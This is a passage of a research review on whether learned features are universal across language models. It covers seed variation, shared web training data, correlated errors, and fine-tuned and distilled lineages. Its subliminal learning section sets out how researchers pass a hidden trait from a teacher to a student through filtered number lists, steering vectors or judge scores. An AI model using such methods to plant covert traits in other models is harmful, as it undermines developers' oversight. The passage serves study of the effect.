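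The reconstruction results only weakly support that conclusion. In a small transformer that McCann trained to match brackets, the SAE explained 97.6% to 99.0% of the variance in other seeds' activations after rotation. But it also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same average and overall spread. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even if its features don't have the same meaning in both networks.

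A more direct check is whether a feature fires on the same tokens in both seeds. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation rose from less than 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features reached a correlation above 0.5, so about half or more still matched poorly.

Another result in the preprint is hard to reconcile with its main claim. SAEs trained separately on different seeds had nearly the same feature directions before any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If the seeds' coordinates really differed by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among about 4,000 features would typically have a similarity below 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same random directions and moved little during training, in which case the similarity would not be evidence about the models. Testing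 this would require repeating the experiment with differently initialized SAEs.

A rotation of the residual stream also can't explain why so few neurons recur. If one network were a rotated copy of another, with its weights adjusted to match, each neuron would still compute almost exactly the same thing, and Gurnee and colleagues would have found a partner for nearly every neuron. They found one for a few percent, so the seeds must differ in more than their coordinates. McCann found similar evidence in bracket-matching models. After he aligned pairs of seeds as well as he could, the effects of removing each component in one seed correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects of removing its counterpart in the other.

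### Why passing and failing count differently

If two networks trained with the same recipe but different random seeds learn different features, the recipe is not enough to determine which features a network learns. The task can't be enough either, since it is only part of the recipe. A single pair of seeds can show this even though the two networks are closely related, because any shared cause would have made them more alike.

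Agreement among seeds, unlike disagreement, could come from the rest of the recipe, which all the runs share. Suppose every recipe either always produces a certain feature or never does. Finding the feature in one run then supports the claim that most recipes produce it. But a second run of the same recipe is certain to have the feature whether or not the claim is true, so a hundred seeds are no better evidence for it than one.

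A few extra seeds are worth training because a recipe may produce a feature in some runs and not in others. If it produces the feature with probability *q*, then *n* seeds will all have it with probability *qⁿ*. A long run of agreement shows that *q* is close to 1 for this recipe. It also shows that the feature wasn't an accident of one set of starting weights, which examining a single network cannot do. But it doesn't show what *q* is for other recipes. In He et al.'s circuits, for example, five seeds of one recipe all needed two attention heads, while GPT-2 small, from another recipe, needed three.

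The main caveat to this argument is that researchers can miss a match that exists, so disagreement among seeds is not always decisive either. Before treating a mismatch as evidence, they should check that their method finds a match where one certainly exists, such as between a network and a copy of it with the neurons shuffled or the residual stream rotated.

The networks also have to belong to the population that the claim is about. Of the fifty Pythia runs, van der Wal and colleagues identified two outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on at least one task. If the claim covers only networks that do the task well, a missing feature in one of these runs would be poor evidence against it. The mismatches in neurons and in layers do not depend on such runs. Rivière and Trott found the split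 between layers 3 and 4 across nine seeds of a model size with no outliers.

Counting papers instead of seeds doesn't help much either. Van der Wal and colleagues; Trott; Rivière and Trott; Fehlauer and colleagues; and McCann all studied runs from the same Pythia collection. Its five model sizes are technically five recipes because their architectures differ, but they share the same training text, tokenizer and learning-rate schedule. When these studies agree that something happens at about step 1,000, their agreement is mostly repeated evidence about one set of training choices.

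## How much do models from different laboratories have in common?

Comparing models from different developers should test universality more strictly than comparing models trained from different seeds, because each developer chooses its own data, tokenizer and settings, though many of these choices are the same. Developers publish little about them, so researchers have looked for signs of overlap in the models' behaviour, mainly by counting how often separate models make the same mistakes.

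### One web archive behind many datasets

Most language models learn largely from web pages, and many developers get those pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web. The archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi, which come from five different companies, all trained on parts of it. The Mozilla Foundation reports that the archive supplied the vast majority of the training data for the original model behind ChatGPT.

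Raw web pages contain a lot of spam and boilerplate, so research groups filter the archive and publish the result. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes DCLM-Baseline, which reuses the filtering rules of an older collection, RefinedWeb. Developers then combine these datasets. The web text for the small model in *SmolLM2* (2025) is 60% FineWeb-Edu, an "educational" selection from FineWeb, and 40% DCLM. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, lists both among its English sources.

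FineWeb-Edu's makers selected its pages with a classifier trained on ratings from Meta's Llama 3. Llama's ratings therefore influenced which pages a model trained on FineWeb-Edu learns from, although the model doesn't learn from Llama's answers.

Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, measured how much separately published datasets overlap. They pooled seven Arabic collections, grouped documents with an estimated similarity of at least 80%, and kept one document from each group. This cut the pool by 41%, from 301 billion tokens to 178 billion. The cuts for Turkish and Hindi were 45% and 42%. Some of the deleted text may have been repeats within one collection. About 30% of the remaining Arabic text, or 54 billion tokens, had appeared in at least two collections. Two developers who picked different collections would therefore share a good deal of text, but most of the distinct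 text came from only one collection.

Alrashed and Orabona treat a document that appears in two collections as one that two independent teams judged worth keeping. This is doubtful for their most prominent example, C4 and CulturaX, which share over 9 billion Arabic tokens. As they mention elsewhere in the paper, the makers of CulturaX built it by merging mC4, the multilingual edition of C4, with another collection. Much of the overlap was therefore probably copied, and datasets, like models, can descend from one another.

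The overlap between two datasets also depends on which one it is measured against. In *Agaram 2.5B*'s Tamil data, 58% of the text in C4 also occurs in CulturaX, but only 7% of CulturaX occurs in C4. A single overlap figure for two models' training data would hide this difference.

Datasets drawn from the same archive don't necessarily contain similar text either. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares two quality filters on one 2021 snapshot of Common Crawl, and only 368 web domains were in the top 1,000 for both. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large openly licensed collection that mostly avoids web crawls. A comparison with FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains found less than 2% of the pages and 1% of the domain names in common.

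### What developers disclose

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) sorts models into three groups by how much their developers release. Developers of proprietary models reveal the least, developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, and a few projects release everything, including the training data. Laws now require some disclosure, but so far developers have given little detail. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reviewed the statements that OpenAI and Anthropic posted under California's training-data law and found that neither company names a specific dataset. The European Union requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, although they have until August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 of these summaries and found vague and incomplete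 information.

The training data of the models below is easier to trace. *ClueWeb22* (2022), a paper on another web collection, gives the origins of several older datasets, and *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) identifies Pythia's training data.

| Model | Training text | From Common Crawl? | Documented in |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | C4 | Yes | *ClueWeb22* |
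| GPT-2 | WebText: pages that got at least three upvotes on Reddit | No, OpenAI scraped the pages itself | *ClueWeb22* |
| Pythia | Part of the Pile | In part | *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*; *ClueWeb22* |
| OLMo (first family) | Dolma, which its makers released in full | In part, with additions such as Wikipedia | *From Tokens To Agents*; *DataComp-LM* |
| SmolLM2 | Web text: 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM | Yes, for the web text | *SmolLM2* |
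| OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | No dataset named | Not disclosed | Goodwin |

Developers can reuse tokenizers and architectures even more easily than data, because the files of any open-weight model include both. Wang and colleagues, for example, reused part of GPT-2's vocabulary. Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with Llama 2's architecture, and 141 of the 210 possible pairs had separate weights but the same architecture.

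### How often do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. The paper uses only these questions because the correctness of an answer can explain why two models agree on it, but not why they make the same mistake.

The study used answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. HELM, run by Stanford, had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The Hugging Face leaderboard had 349 open models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The average there was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs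 on HELM matched more often than chance.

Some of the closest pairs were related models. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds vision to a related text model, gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. An undisclosed common origin would explain this, though the answers alone can't prove it.

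The researchers then ran a regression to see which characteristics of a pair of models predict how often they agree. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy with different companies and architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both got wrong. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Pairs of similar size also agreed more often. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points.

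Predicted agreement was higher for more accurate models, even after the regression accounted for these characteristics. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, it rose by 5 points on Hugging Face and by nearly 14 on HELM. Kim and colleagues conclude that newer models may be converging in their outputs even when they differ on the surface.

Several details weaken the regression as evidence. The HELM regression omits architecture and size because many of the models are proprietary, so the accuracy coefficient may partly reflect their effects. On Hugging Face, many entries are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models. Two models with the same architecture therefore often have the same parent, and some of the 7.6 points probably comes from copied weights. The regression also treats 60,726 pairs as its observations, although they come from only 349 models,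 each appearing in 348 pairs, so its very small standard errors are probably underestimates.

### Errors on numerical questions

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi problems from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Fermi problems ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. The paper measures each error in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too large has an error of 1.

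Each model answered each question about 350 times. Averaging a model's errors on a question removes most of the random variation and leaves the error it tends to make. Fortuna and Bertalanič correlated these averages across the questions for each of the 105 pairs of models, and the mean correlation was 0.827.

That correlation is inflated by how the error is defined. The error is the logarithm of the model's answer minus the logarithm of the true answer, which is the same for both models and ranges from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰ across the questions. Two models that knew nothing and always guessed one million would therefore have perfectly correlated errors. The correlation fell to between 0.64 and 0.67 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme questions, for example by capping large errors, and it was between 0.60 and 0.69 when they removed the models' general tendency to overestimate small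 quantities and underestimate large ones. A correlation of about 0.65 is still high, and a shared habit of guessing middling numbers does not explain it.

The same problem affects a result about better-known models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of a "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. It measured each error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and Spiro describes the three as "a single oracle with noise." But if half of the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters choose their probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would correlate at 0.86, because both subtract the same outcome. So 0.77 does not by itself show that the models have anything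 in common. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from other research, and the contrast is fair only if that research measured errors in the same way.

### Does it matter who built the model?

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear effect of model family. In their study, pairs of models from the same family correlated at 0.833 and pairs from different families at 0.825, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

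The table shows these results together and includes a third dataset from Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. The researchers correlated the models' deviations from human ratings.

| Data | Models | What the study compares | Different company or family | Added by a shared company or family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 349 | Same wrong option | 40% | 6.6 points |
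| Kim and colleagues, HELM | 71 | Same wrong option | 60% | 2.2 points |
| Kim and colleagues, résumés | 20 | Correlation of rating errors | 0.65 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, Fermi problems | 15 | Correlation of average errors | 0.825 | 0.008 (not significant) |

The company effect is largest on Hugging Face, where the regression has the most models and the leaderboard has the most fine-tuned copies. The Fermi study had much less chance of detecting such an effect. Seven of its 15 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and the only other family with more than one model is Llama, with two. Qwen models make up 21 of the 22 same-family pairs, so the result is mostly about Qwen. The family comparison also appears to use the uncorrected correlations, in which the extreme questions bring every pair close to 0.83, making a family effect hard to detect.

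Fortuna and Bertalanič did find that models of the same generation correlated more strongly than other pairs (0.871 against 0.824, p = 0.02). They describe the test as exploratory, and there are only about six same-generation pairs, presumably ones such as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Still, the finding fits with the Hugging Face result if models are closely related only when they share a parent model or most of a training recipe, and a company's name is a poor guide to that.

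In both papers, most of the similarity between models is unrelated to whether they come from the same company. On Hugging Face, models from different companies with different architectures matched about 27 points more often than random choice predicts, which is four times the effect of a shared company. On HELM, the excess is twelve times that effect. Keeping only one model per company would therefore leave most of the shared errors in place. Similarly, Pennell and Reichler found that dropping closely related climate models hardly changed the effective number of models.

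### What shared mistakes can show

The comparison with random choice exaggerates how much the models share, because wrong options are not equally tempting. Many people who have never studied a subject would choose the same plausible wrong answer, too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, built a stricter baseline for 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match anyway. The expected rate of shared wrong answers, among cases where at least one of the two models is wrong, is then

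p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂) × h,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and h is the average chance that two wrong answers match. Tieman and Markou rescaled the observed rate so that 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means complete agreement. Pairs of models averaged about 0.14, so some excess agreement survives the stricter baseline.

Even this excess could partly come from the difficulty of the questions. The formula uses each model's overall error rate and treats the models' mistakes as independent. But some questions are hard for every model, so two models are wrong together more often than the formula predicts.

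Faulty answer keys have a similar effect, especially on accurate models. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and good models answer all of these questions correctly. The faulty key then accounts for 3 of the 40 points of error for a model that scores 60%, but 3 of the 10 points for a model that scores 90%. Accurate models would therefore appear to share more mistakes even if they had nothing else in common. This could explain some of Kim and colleagues' accuracy effect. They make a related point, that some wrong options may be closer to correct and attract better models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question whose listed answer is B, though all four of the models tested chose D.

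Fortuna and Bertalanič checked how much faulty answer keys affected their results. They flagged questions on which the models agreed with one another but were far from the official answer, and found 29 out of 529. They could independently verify the answers to four of these, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Dropping all 29 reduced the models' average shared error per question by only 5.3%, so faulty keys are not the main cause of that error. The check would miss smaller mistakes in the key, since it flagged only questions where the models' answers differed from the official one by a factor of about 30 or more.

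The format of a test can also create shared errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for patterns in which questions 24 models got right and wrong. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the question. It also depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When a question counted as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation, only a marginal excess remained, which Ali linked after the fact to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. The result shows how one odd model can produce a pattern that seems to belong to the whole collection, although the test uses only whether each answer is right and could miss models that choose the same wrong option.

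Every pair of models faces the same hard or faulty questions, so these can't easily explain why some pairs of equally accurate models share more errors than others. Such differences are better evidence of a cause in the models themselves. Kim and colleagues found differences of this kind associated with company and architecture. Tieman and Markou found one associated with the models' writing. Using free-text answers to 100 unrelated prompts, they measured how much more a compression program could shrink two models' texts together than separately, which is a rough test of shared patterns. After they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, pairs whose texts had less in common tended to share fewer mistakes on all ten benchmarks. The average correlation was weak, at −0.22, and on six of the benchmarks the effect could not be distinguished from zero.

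None of these studies examines the models' internals. If many websites repeat the same false date for a battle, two models trained on those websites may both give that date, yet they could store it in quite different features. He and colleagues saw something similar with correct answers, where two models recalled facts perfectly but used circuits of different sizes. A shared error is therefore evidence that two models are not independent, but only weak evidence that they have learned the same features.

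Spiro's comparison also doesn't identify the shared cause. Spiro suggests overlapping data, similar later training on human feedback, and the transformer architecture as candidates. The three models differ in all of these at once, as do most models from different companies, so comparing finished models cannot separate the effects. Separating them would take models trained to differ in one factor at a time.

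## Do fine-tuned, distilled and same-family models add new samples?

Developers often build a new model from an existing one, by copying its weights or training on its answers. The new model adds a sample to a test of universality only if it acquired the feature being tested on its own. To judge that, researchers need to know what it got from the original model.

### Copied weights

A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its parent, and further training often changes it only slightly. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each of the parent's weight matrices W₀ and learns a correction to it:

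W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, α scales the correction, and r is its rank. A rank-8 correction can change a matrix along at most eight directions, out of several thousand in a typical model.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Google's Gemma-1-2B with its fine-tuned "Instruct" version. They ran the same text through both models and paired each SAE feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated best. They then dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spacing, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features matched a single partner. About half of the pairs remained, versus about 20% in most of their comparisons between different models.

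SVCCA finds the weighted combinations of the two sets of feature directions that correlate most strongly, and averages those correlations. On the surviving pairs, the parent and its copy scored 0.84, while random pairings scored 0.008. The pairs that dropped out don't prove that fine-tuning destroyed half of the features, since SAEs trained separately on the same model also learn partly different features.

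A fine-tuned copy of a model adds almost no evidence that a feature is universal. Suppose fine-tuning preserves 95% of the parent's features, whether they are universal or peculiar to that parent. A feature found in the parent then has a 95% chance of being in the copy either way. Finding it there has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.95, or 1, so it doesn't change the odds that the feature is universal.

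Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. It works best when the models were fine-tuned from a common ancestor. Separate training runs put their hidden units in unrelated orders, so a simple average would mix unrelated units. A merged model is therefore usually not a new independent sample, even if a leaderboard lists it separately. Its features could have come from any of the models merged into it.

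### Training on a teacher's answers

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student can learn either from text the teacher wrote (hard labels) or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token (soft labels). Soft labels carry more information per token.

A distilled model can get its starting weights from one family and its training text from another. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill-Qwen models by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models on answers from its own model R1. A distilled model also doesn't inherit every behaviour of the model that supplied its weights. Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw problems from a mathematics benchmark during training. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which that model, given the first 60% of a problem, completed the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. The two distilled models tested in the paper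 had almost no such recall (0.2% to 3.4%). They may still benefit from the original model's exposure to the problems without being able to recite them.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from outputs that have no visible connection to it. They called this subliminal learning. In their main experiment, the trait was a love of owls. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they followed with small changes:

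1. Researchers give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You love cats." This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a student on these numbers. The student is a copy of the same base model, without the instruction about cats.
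5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student then names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B, but not when teacher and student started from different base models. Their theoretical explanation is that if the two models begin with the same weights, then under certain conditions a training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the change in the teacher's weights.

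*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect in terms of steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Instructing the teacher to love an animal acts much like adding such a vector, and training the student on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. When the researchers reset the student's activations along that direction to the base model's values, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared.

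Different models represent a concept along different directions, which would explain why the trait passes only between models that share a base model. Blank and colleagues checked this by steering OLMo-3-7B with its own vector for a trait while it processed numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait. The vector made those numbers harder for OLMo to predict.

Abilities can pass between models in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters, and this teacher reached 97.6% accuracy. Students trained on the teacher's answers to general instructions gained 16.8 percentage points at counting letters if they started from the same Qwen model, and 32.5 points when only the attention layers of teacher and student were trained. A student built on Nemotron, a different base model, reached 9.5% accuracy, against 9.3% for its control.

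Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. After one set of runs, the student named wolves 50.4% of the time with its training system prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Sharing a base model therefore does not guarantee transfer.

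### Does the student need the teacher's weights?

Models built from the same base model share their starting weights, data order and training text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separated these factors, using Pythia-160M, several versions of it, and OLMo models with 1 billion parameters. Each student learned from a teacher's filtered numbers, and control students learned from numbers written by a model without the trait. The table gives the share of students that named the target animal with a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students only.

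| What the teacher's base model and the student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything (same trained model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything (same trained model) | 86% | 9.6 |
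| OLMo: starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia-160M with Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia with OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every row, so it does not require the student to share the teacher's weights, but it was by far the strongest when the student did. Sharing only the random starting weights helped much less than sharing the trained ones, and among the OLMo models it helped no more than sharing the training text.

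The last column also overstates the gains between separately trained models, because it leaves out students that failed to beat the controls. In the Pythia row where the models shared neither ingredient, 81% of students failed. Some of the largest gains between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability. Effects this small took thousands of runs to establish, so the smaller experiments that found no transfer could have missed them. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect in Pythia-160M after training all the weights, which contradicts Nief and colleagues on that point.

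The PolyPythias collection includes models that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that these models had used the same starting weights, so they trained two new models. The seed studies described earlier used a different group of runs, in which both the starting weights and the data order vary.

Tang and colleagues got a different result with soft labels. Each student wrote its own text, and the teacher supplied next-token probabilities. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer was hardly subliminal, because the teacher gave animal words higher probabilities and the student could learn from those directly, even when no animal appeared in the text. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M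 to Pythia-410M, but a weaker effect remained between copies of the same model.

These results suggest that a distilled student whose weights come from a different family than its teacher's is close to a separate sample for quirks that the teacher's outputs don't reveal, since few of these pass between different base models. For anything the outputs show openly, the student isn't a separate sample, because it was trained to reproduce those outputs. The evidence covers preferences and skills, mostly in small models. The experiments did not test whether students also develop the same SAE features or circuits as their teachers.

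### Text and scores from other models

A model can also learn from text that another model wrote, without anyone intending to copy that model, when the text is in a web crawl or a synthetic dataset. The model trained on it picks up the text's content and style, along with any statistical patterns characteristic of the model that wrote it.

Watermarks can be used to trace such habits. A watermark is a deliberate bias in a model's word choices, too slight for readers to notice but detectable by a statistical test. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes one for mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many subnetworks. The researchers had a watermarked model continue 40,000 passages, then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the results. The Llama model has no such subnetworks but still acquired the watermark, so statistical habits can pass between architectures. However, it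 was fine-tuned only on the watermarked model's text, so the experiment is weak evidence about a crawl in which such text makes up 1%.

Ordinary prose seems to carry preferences between model families more easily than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers in which a preference passed between families through text, even after researchers had filtered out references to it. Prose can contain associations that a filter misses.

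Developers also use models as judges to score a student model's answers during reinforcement learning. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 48 experiments in which a judge's trait could reach the student only through the judge's scores. Traits transferred in some combinations of student, judge and trait but not in others. A model might therefore have acquired a trait from another model even if its developer truthfully reports that it never trained on another model's text.

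### Successive releases from one developer

A family name is a poor guide to whether models share weights. Zhu and colleagues found no sign of copied weights between Llama 2-70B and Llama 3.1-70B (p = 0.57), although Meta made both. They did find weights copied from Llama 2-70B in Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. But models that share no weights may still share most of a training recipe, and a developer may use one model to train the next.

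This affects how far to trust universality studies that stay within a family. Lan and colleagues, who introduced the idea that SAE feature spaces are similar across models even when the individual features differ, compared these pairs:

- Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m
- Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B
- Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B
- Llama 3-8B-Instruct with Llama 3.1-8B
- Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-9B, each with its own fine-tuned version

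Their method paired features by comparing activations on the same tokens, which required the models to share a tokenizer. Every pair of models therefore came from a single developer. The best-matched layers reported for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The Llama pair scored 0.3 on the 7% of features that remained after filtering.

Lan and colleagues concluded that some groups of features may be universal across language models. The random pairings are a weak control for that claim, because they show how unrelated features would score but not how two models would score just because they had the same tokenizer and similar training data. The two Gemma 2 models would be even more closely related if both were trained on the probabilities of the same larger model. Tang and colleagues cite the Gemma 2 report as an example of training small models this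 way.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied similar models, and even these did not always match. Features for country names scored 0.72 between the two Pythia models, well above chance. They scored only 0.39 between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, which was not significantly better than random pairings (p = 0.07), though that comparison had only 21 feature pairs and may have been too small to show a significant match.

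*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a 2026 workshop paper, studies the circuits that transformers from several families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, use to compare two numbers. The Qwen models had very similar circuits across sizes, in which a few attention heads wrote the relevant signal. In the models from other families, the information emerged much earlier and was spread over many components.

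A study of Qwen models alone would have made this circuit look universal. The Qwen models could agree because of copied weights, distillation or a common recipe, and this comparison can't show which. The disagreement between families is more informative because it rules out the claim that every network that does this task well uses the same circuit. These networks could still all follow a more general principle, which is the weak form of universality.

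### Inferring ancestry

When developers don't document a model's origins, researchers can sometimes infer them. Tests on weights are the most reliable. The cross-architecture version of Zhu and colleagues' test gave nearly uniform p-values for 141 unrelated pairs, as a valid test should. Zhu and colleagues also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different starting weights. At one of four checkpoints, the test gave a p-value of 0.027, so a 5% threshold would wrongly flag the two models as related. Related pairs gave p-values too small for a computer to represent, though, so a far stricter threshold would avoid such errors and still detect those pairs.

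Similar outputs are a much worse guide to shared ancestry. Zhu and colleagues measured how far various models' next-token predictions were from those of Llama 2-7B. CodeLlama, which Meta made by fine-tuning Llama 2 for programming, was further away than two independently trained models, so judging ancestry by output similarity would wrongly rank those two as closer relatives of Llama 2-7B.

More careful methods also work from outputs, but each needs something that outsiders may not have:

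- *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that names a set of likely relatives for a model. In tests with two true relatives among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average. The relative has to be among the candidates.
- *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact p-values for whether a model descends from another, but the tester needs the parent's training data.
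- *Watermark Basins* (2026) shows how to detect distillation when the teacher's text has a watermark. On 65 combinations of model and sampling temperature with no link to the teacher, the rate of false accusations matched the chosen threshold. Teachers without watermarks are out of reach.
- Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained models with and without a teacher's reasoning traces and used them to calibrate a test for distillation. It caught every distilled model at a threshold meant to accuse 2% of innocent ones. They used one teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and one type of student.

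Chen and Du call unauthorized distillation a growing threat to developers but do not estimate how common it is. Finding no match between two models' weights doesn't rule out distillation, because a student's weights can be entirely separate from its teacher's. Outsiders also can't compare the weights of closed models.

### Counting a lineage

In a test of whether a feature arises independently in different networks, models from one lineage count as one sample. Llama 2-7B, CodeLlama, Llemma, Orca 2 and Vicuna 1.5 come from several organizations, but the last four derive from Llama 2's weights. If they inherited a feature from Llama 2, that feature arose only once.

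The rule applies to each feature separately, so a model can count as a new sample for one claim but not for another. Suppose that Llama 2 lacks a feature, and that CodeLlama and Orca 2, which were trained separately from Llama 2's weights, both have it. Then the feature probably arose twice. Llemma would not add a third origin, because it started from CodeLlama's weights and would have inherited the feature. The two origins are still weaker evidence than two networks trained from scratch, because something in Llama 2 may have made the feature easy to acquire. Similarly, a distilled student can share one feature with the model that supplied its weights and another with its teacher.

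Researchers who want to know whether a feature survives further training need the models that this rule discounts. One example is the recall that disappeared in the distilled Qwen models. For this question, each parent model counts as one sample. A hundred fine-tuned copies of Gemma-1-2B would give a good estimate of how often its features survive, but they would still be only one sample for the claim that features survive fine-tuning in language models generally.

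## Which shared ingredient produces the agreement?

To find out which shared ingredient makes models agree, researchers can train models that differ in only one ingredient. If the models still agree, their agreement didn't depend on that ingredient. If they don't, the ingredient was at least part of the cause.

### Early evidence from image classifiers

By 2020, several groups had found that accurate image classifiers make similar predictions, and that the better ones rarely fail on images that weaker ones get right. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, suspected that the choice of models was partly responsible, because the most accurate classifiers had nearly all learned from ImageNet or similar datasets in similar ways. They gathered 82 models and compared them with one reference model, a ResNet-50 (a very common image classifier) trained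 on ImageNet. They grouped the models by how they differed from it:

- only in their starting weights;
- in training settings, such as the learning rate;
- in architecture;
- in objective, with the same dataset;
- in dataset, usually a much larger one.

For each pair, they counted the test images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly. They mostly used models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the count. The count rose along the list, from models with different starting weights to models trained on different datasets. The models trained on other data also had different strengths. CLIP-S, which learned from images paired with text, did better on images of human-made objects, while the ResNet-50 did better on images of nature.

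So the earlier agreement came partly from what the classifiers shared. But the models on the list don't vary one ingredient at a time. As Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues point out, a new architecture often comes with new training settings, and the models whose errors differed most from the reference tended to have both a new dataset and a new objective. Only two models differ from the reference only in their objective. The study also measured errors rather than internal features, so it can't show whether the features differed to the same degree.

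### A pattern that appears without any learning

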